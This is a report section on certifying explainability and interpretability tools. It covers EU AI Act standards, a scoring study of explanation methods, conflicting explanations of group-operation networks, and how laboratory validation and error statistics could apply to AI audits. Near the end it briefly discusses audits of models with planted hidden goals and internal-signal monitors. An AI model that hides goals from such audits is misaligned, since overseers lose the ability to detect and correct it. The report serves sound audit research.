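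JTC 21's projects include standards on evaluation methods for computer vision and language processing, but the Luxembourg data sheet lists no JTC 21 title about explanations. European committees can also adopt international documents. However, TS 6254 is guidance by its own description, so adopting it unchanged would not create a pass mark.

### A study that scores methods against the Act

Without a standard, a provider has to decide for itself which explanation method suits the Act. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, propose a "compliance score" to guide that choice. They rate methods on properties such as faithfulness, decide which properties each provision requires, and combine the two into the score.

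They began with 30 surveys that covered more than 100 methods, and concentrated on those that at least ten surveys cited. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties:

- *Faithfulness:* the explanation includes only features that influenced the output, omits only irrelevant ones, and covers the model's full rationale.
- *Robustness:* the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly, and resists manipulation.
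- *Complexity:* the explanation is short, or is detailed, depending on what the provision requires.

ChatGPT produced the first set of ratings. Sovrano and colleagues then checked them against the research literature and changed every one.

One of the three, a legal expert, grouped the Act's provisions into explanation requirements, which the team translated into properties. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The team also excluded methods that do not fit a provision, such as those that explain only single decisions where the Act requires documentation of the whole system. For the rest,

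category score = [ sum of weight × rating ÷ 5 ] ÷ [ sum of weights ]

compliance score = average of the required categories' scores

One example is SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the input features. For Article 86, Sovrano and colleagues require two of the faithfulness properties, and SHAP is rated 5 on both, which gives a score of 1.0. Its robustness ratings are both 4, which gives 0.8, and its brevity rating of 3 gives 0.6. The average of the three scores is 0.80.

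SHAP came first for every provision:

| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP (0.80) | Anchors (0.68) | RuleSHAP (0.67) |
| Articles 13–14 | SHAP (0.84) | RuleSHAP (0.70) | PDP (0.65) |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP (0.76) | RuleSHAP (0.73) | PDP (0.70) |

Anchors finds a short rule, such as "income below €20,000", that nearly always leads to the same prediction. RuleSHAP extracts rules using SHAP values, and a partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the average prediction changes with a feature's value.

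Sovrano and colleagues treat stability as mandatory under Article 86 and give Anchors the lowest possible rating for it, because repeated runs can produce different rules. Anchors still ranks second because its explanations are very short. This is a problem with the formula, because averaging lets a strength make up for a failure, whereas a company normally cannot excuse breaching one legal requirement by doing well on another. Even a rating of 1, which means the method lacks the property, counts as 0.2.

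SHAP's lead depends on its perfect ratings for faithfulness. If they were 3 instead of 5, its score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just below that of Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues tested the ranking by changing the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order stayed the same, but they did not vary the ratings in that test.

Assigning a rating of 5 also means assuming an answer to the question on which the faithfulness metrics differ. In the credit example from Shanklin and colleagues, a notice based on exact Shapley values omitted the two factors most worth fixing, and whether it was faithful depended on which claim it made. Sovrano and colleagues also say that their rating applies to exact SHAP values and that the approximations many people use can be less faithful.

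The legal mapping is also open to dispute. Sovrano and colleagues decided that Article 86 does not require completeness, but the article refers to the "main elements" of a decision, and a court could reasonably expect an explanation to include all of them. Making completeness mandatory would lower SHAP's score to 0.76 and leave three methods tied for second place at 0.67. SHAP would still come first, so this choice matters less than the ratings.

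Sovrano and colleagues state that a high score does not prove compliance and that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study. They used expert ratings because the properties have no metrics that work across methods. The list of properties for each provision may be the most useful result, since a provider's lawyers and engineers could use it to agree on what to test, though they would still need a valid test for each property.

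### General-purpose models

The study does not cover circuits or sparse autoencoders, which researchers use mainly on language models. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission instead directs providers to a voluntary Code of Practice.

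The European Commission describes the Code as a practical tool similar to a harmonised standard, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity. Even a detailed interpretability test in the Code would lack the legal effect of a cited standard. The European standards process has not yet started for the models used in most research into circuits and features.

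## Proposals for certifying interpretability tools

Researchers can agree on how to check one another's claims without waiting for a standards body. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a review system that would eventually give auditors shared guidelines. Certifying a tool would also require measuring how often it is wrong, as testing laboratories already do for chemical and medical tests.

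### One network, three explanations

The dispute over networks trained on group operations motivates the proposal. Each network receives two reorderings of five items and has to give the single reordering equivalent to applying one and then the other. Five items have 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, few enough for researchers to test them all.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network looks up a matrix, or table of numbers, for each of two reorderings, multiplies the matrices and reads off the answer. This works because mathematicians can assign a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. The researchers used ablations to confirm this explanation of the network.

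Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case with single numbers. They proposed that each neuron helps to check a partial fact, such as whether the combined reordering puts item 1 in position 5. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of item and position, are enough to identify any reordering. Mathematicians call the set of reorderings that share such a fact a *coset*. To test this account, the researchers altered the network's neurons, which normally output zero in place of a negative number, so that they turned negative numbers positive instead. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the network's loss fell. The coset account could explain this improvement, which the matrix account did not predict.

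In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly without fully explaining how the neurons work together. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network that could not be using the coset method, and got results in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence that an account was right, though the tests could have shown that an account was wrong.

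To test their own account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses an explanation of a network to check whether the network's answers can be guaranteed right. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must also be right. If the difference could be 6, the program can't guarantee that the real network is right on that input.

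Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. It gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, and the researchers found specific ways in which many of these departed from the explanation. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. The researchers caution that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices that may be too pessimistic.

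Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on methodological inconsistencies that made the two earlier papers incomparable. This explanation does not fully fit, because all three teams used the same task and the same kind of network. Both earlier teams had also run ablations, as Lan and colleagues' guidelines recommend, so a reviewer with a checklist might well have passed both papers. The third team made progress by finding structure that the others had missed and by devising a stricter test. The case therefore supports continuing to review papers after publication more than it supports using a checklist.

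### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues want a public platform for results that do not fit into papers, such as failed replications, small corrections and half-finished experiments. Researchers already share these in forum comments, posts on X and Discord chats, where others may never find them. In one forum comment, a researcher reported retesting the indirect object circuit with a different method and recovering only a fraction of the original logit difference.

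On the same platform, researchers would propose guidelines and debate them, citing experiments as evidence. Professional auditors could adopt the guidelines that held up, and the community could revise them at any time.

A third part of the proposal would trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, down to the specific plot in a paper. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. Software could also estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and people would check the estimates. These estimates would fall quickly as a claim relied on more assumptions. If a claim needs five independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. But the proposal has no tested way to estimate how likely each assumption is to hold.

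Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users for the platform. They hope researchers will take part to build a public record of good reviews, since checking other people's work currently earns little credit.

### What biology and medicine offer as models

Two of the precedents they cite are MIAME, a reporting guideline in biology, and GRADE, a rating system in medicine.

MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment) lists what researchers must report so that others can interpret and independently verify their results. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. In the early 2000s, scientists began to question how far the results depended on researchers' choices, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*. In 2002, MIAME's sponsors persuaded journals including *Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet* to require it.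 *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, 2009) reports that most scientific journals had adopted the guidelines and discusses where the guidelines failed.

An equivalent for circuits would require researchers to report the replacement values, metric, threshold, prompts and random seeds, which are among the choices Mahale varied. A second team could then repeat the analysis exactly. But a fully documented experiment can still be bad, and journals probably have less power to enforce a rule because interpretability researchers publish so much on forums and as preprints.

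Reviewers use GRADE to rate how confident a doctor can be in a body of evidence. According to *The need to reform our assessment of evidence from clinical trials*, they consider the design of the studies, how well researchers carried them out, whether the results agree, and how directly the results apply to the question. They then rate the evidence high, moderate, low or very low. Before the third paper on group operations, a reviewer would have marked down both accounts because the two teams disagreed. If the question was about language models, the reviewer would also have marked them down because the results didn't apply directly.

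GRADE rates recommendations separately from evidence. *Moving toward the Development and Effective Implementation of High-Quality Guidelines* notes that weaker evidence can sometimes support a strong recommendation. This separation would be useful to a regulator, which might reasonably delay the release of a powerful model because of weak evidence that it deceives people. But interpretability researchers have no outcome comparable to patient recovery, which medical researchers can usually observe.

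### An audit that turns on the metric

Lan and colleagues warn that a study which passes a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". Their own worked example illustrates this. Clinicians use a model to identify possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions, and a hypothetical study claims to have found the components responsible. The auditors find no problems with the definition of the behaviour, the code, the altered prompts or the baselines, and they reproduce the main results with new random seeds.

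They then notice that the study's only measure of success was the probability of the label "urgent". When they recalculate the results using the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the central claim, which they would have approved if their checklist had ended with reproducing the results.

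The two measures can conflict. Suppose the logits are 1 for "urgent", 1 for "non-urgent" and 2 for all other answers together, which gives "urgent" a probability of about 21%. If restoring a component changes the logits to 1, 1.2 and 0, that probability rises to 39% because the other answers become less likely, even though the model now prefers "non-urgent".

The logit difference suits this choice between two labels, but it is not safe to use in every audit. Geng and colleagues found that a score based on logit differences can rank the worse of two circuits higher.

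### A framework with five dimensions

Barez and colleagues describe Lan and colleagues' discussion as "largely conceptual", although Lan, Oozeer and Barez helped to write both papers. The survey proposes specific metrics in five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the measured effects of changing the components? | Correlation between scores and effects; average error; how far transplanting a component's signals transfers the behaviour |
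| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Loss recovered; share of prompts on which the components matter; unexplained variance |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between random seeds; sensitivity to settings; consistency between paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them; performance kept with only them; share of their effect that falls on the target behaviour |
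| Human interpretability | Do people understand and benefit from the explanation? | Improvement in predicting the model; improvement in fixing errors; agreement between readers |

Researchers would define the behaviour and choose baselines, such as random directions, then run the method with varied seeds and settings. They would report the results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable ones.

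Several metrics are useful mainly in combination. For example, a method that exaggerated every effect tenfold would still correlate perfectly with the measured effects, but its average error would be high. The measured effects also depend on the replacement values, so the framework has the same problem that Miller and colleagues described.

Other metrics need tighter definitions before a standard could use them. Behavioural coverage, for example, is the share of prompts on which replacing the components changes performance by at least a chosen minimum. On the indirect object task, the average logit difference is 3.56. If replacing one attention head changed this difference by 0.2 on every prompt, the head would have 100% coverage with a minimum of 0.1, even though it would account for only about 6% of the behaviour.

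Specificity has a different problem. Its formula is

specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ sum of the effects on the target and control behaviours

with every effect counted as positive. Suppose a component has an effect of 2 on the target and 0.5 on each control. With three controls its specificity is 2 ÷ 3.5, or 57%. With twelve it is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. Sensitivity to settings is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the average, and this gap can only widen as a researcher tries more settings. Both metrics therefore tend to favour whoever tests least, unless a standard fixes the list of controls and settings.

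Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the full evaluation is expensive, that human studies are slow and subjective, and that results may depend on the task. The framework also has no metric for how often a method misses a mechanism that is present or reports one that is absent, and an auditor would need both rates. Lan and colleagues' draft guidelines come closer to meeting this need because they require a method to recover known mechanisms, where these exist, before anyone applies it to an ordinary model.

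### How a testing laboratory validates a method

A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead faces a similar problem, because it cannot see the lead directly. The main standard for such laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019), from Luxembourg's accreditation body OLAS, explains how to satisfy it. A laboratory that develops its own method, or uses a standard one outside its intended scope, must validate the method before receiving accreditation for it.

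The laboratory can start by testing samples that contain a known amount of lead and comparing its readings with the true values. It then measures *repeatability* by testing the same sample several times with the same staff and equipment. Other laboratories test the same material with their own staff and equipment to measure *reproducibility*. Part 2 of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) covers how to determine both. The laboratory also finds the *detection limit*, the smallest amount of lead the method can reliably detect. It varies conditions such as temperature to see whether the results change. *Method validation*, a list from the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes interference from other substances in the sample.

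Each step has a counterpart for interpretability tools:

| Laboratory step | Counterpart for an interpretability tool | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against a reference | Run the tool on models with a known mechanism or planted behaviour | Yes, mostly on small models or with artificial behaviours |
| Repeatability | Repeat the analysis with new seeds or prompts | Yes, often with large differences |
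| Robustness | Vary the metric, replacement values and other settings | Yes, as in Mahale's study |
| Reproducibility | Give several laboratories the same models and written procedure, and measure how far their findings differ | Not in the studies described so far; Mahale simulated analysts |
| Detection limit | Make a planted behaviour rarer or weaker until the tool misses it | Only in part, as when autoencoders missed rare features in artificial data |
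| Interference | Include sound models with odd but harmless habits | Yes, on a handful of models |
| Stated scope | List the models, behaviours and conditions that the validation covers | Informally, when papers name what they tested |

The reproducibility study would be easier to run than its chemical equivalent in one respect, because every laboratory could receive an exact copy of the same model, whereas water samples can deteriorate or differ slightly. To measure the detection limit, researchers could plant a behaviour that appears in 50%, 10%, 1% or 0.1% of conversations and report the lowest rate at which a tool still finds it. An auditor who found nothing could then state how common a behaviour would have to be for the tool to detect it.

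ISO/IEC 17025 requires validation to be as extensive as the application needs and does not set one pass mark for every method. The *Guides* from Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, advise setting a target for each characteristic before the experiments begin. Interpretability researchers could do the same without first agreeing on a general threshold for faithfulness.

According to OLAS, a laboratory that changes a validated method must determine the effect of the change, and validate the method again if the change affects the original results. An audit tool that relies on a language model could need new tests whenever its developer updates that model.

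### When most alarms are false

Medical laboratories evaluate a yes-or-no test by measuring how often it detects a condition that is present (sensitivity) and how often it gives a negative result for people who do not have the condition (specificity, in a different sense from the one above). As with the labels for rare features, a test that scores well on both can still produce mostly false alarms if the condition is rare.

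Suppose a tool catches 90% of flawed models and clears 95% of sound ones, and a regulator uses it on 10,000 models, of which 2% are flawed.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, about 27%, are correct. On a benchmark where half the models were flawed, about 95% of the same tool's alarms would be correct. A certificate that reported only the benchmark figure would badly mislead the regulator.

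The tool would still be useful for screening. A cleared model has about a 0.2% chance of being flawed, compared with 2% before the test. The regulator could then apply a second tool with the same error rates to the 670 flagged models. If the two tools' errors were independent, the second would flag 162 flawed models and about 25 sound ones, so roughly 87% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Together, the tools would miss 38 of the 200 flawed models. Their errors may not be independent, however, because a harmless quirk that triggers a false alarm in one tool could easily trigger one in the other.

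For 90% of a single tool's alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 20 of the 9,800 sound models, a false alarm rate of 0.2%. Proving a rate that low takes a lot of testing.

### How many trials a certificate needs

If a tool's true error rate is *p*, its chance of making no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians usually solve

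(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 56 trials, *p* is just over 5%. A tool that was wrong 5% of the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all 56 right. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without an error, or about 470 if the tool makes one mistake. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 sound models without a false alarm.

AuditBench's 56 models include four versions of each of 14 behaviours, so even a perfect score would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. If a tool always succeeded or failed on all four versions together, there would in effect be only 14 trials, and the upper bound would be about 19%.

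Misses and false alarms need separate trials, and even three hundred models with planted behaviours would leave a tool's performance on natural faults uncertain.

### Training to the test

A fixed benchmark becomes less informative as developers optimise their tools for it, even if nobody sees the answers. If certification requires no errors on 56 models, a tool with a true error rate of 5% has about a 6% chance of passing. If its developer submits 20 variants with the same error rate, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 69%.

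Lan and colleagues recommend private test sets, checks for leaked test material, and disclosure of any way the developer could have learned about the benchmark. These precautions help, but a developer with unlimited attempts could still pass a private test by luck, so a certifier would have to limit attempts or use new models each time. Similarly, OLAS considers it essential for laboratories to participate regularly in interlaboratory tests where such tests exist.

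Someone other than the developer should run the tests. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard companies' internal AI audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. It also lists the lack of standardised tools and metrics among the obstacles to AI audits, so an independent auditor would currently have to choose its own.

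### Standards that come too early

Another objection is that an early standard could preserve weak methods. Once companies have paid for certificates based on one metric, they have a reason to resist a better one. Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as activation patching are likely to last even as particular tools change, and that guidelines can be minimal and open to revision. They add that the literature may become too large to organise if the field waits.

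The first reply is only partly convincing. Activation patching may remain in use, but the preferred replacement values and metrics have already changed several times, and those choices often determine the result. Constant revision also suits researchers better than companies, which need to know whether a certificate issued in March will still be valid in June.

A standard could avoid much of this problem by specifying how to validate a tool instead of which tool to use. ISO/IEC 17025, for example, recommends published standard methods but lets a laboratory develop its own if it shows that the method suits the purpose. An interpretability standard could similarly require error rates on unpublished models, a detection limit, a comparison between laboratories and a stated scope. A new kind of tool could then replace an old one without a change to the standard.

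### Certificates for a narrow use

Certification is most realistic for a narrow claim that an assessor can test many times. One example is the claim that a monitor can detect requests for malware by reading one model's internal signals. Each trial is a message instead of a whole model, so an assessor could test the monitor on thousands of labelled examples and measure low error rates precisely. The certificate would list the model version, the languages and the kinds of request covered.

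Certification could also cover methods for explaining credit denials. Lan and colleagues report that American examiners now require lenders to validate the methods they use to find the reasons for a denial. An assessor could train hundreds of small credit models with known rules and check how often a method identified the factors that had lowered an applicant's score. The regulator would first have to decide how to treat factors that act together, because Shanklin and colleagues found that the current rules do not specify this.

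An auditor could often check the narrowest claims without an interpretability tool, for example by changing an applicant's postcode and running the credit model again. No such check exists for a claim that a frontier model is not hiding a goal. To certify a tool for testing that claim, an assessor would need many models that had developed hidden goals on their own, but audit exercises so far have used models in which researchers planted the hidden goals.
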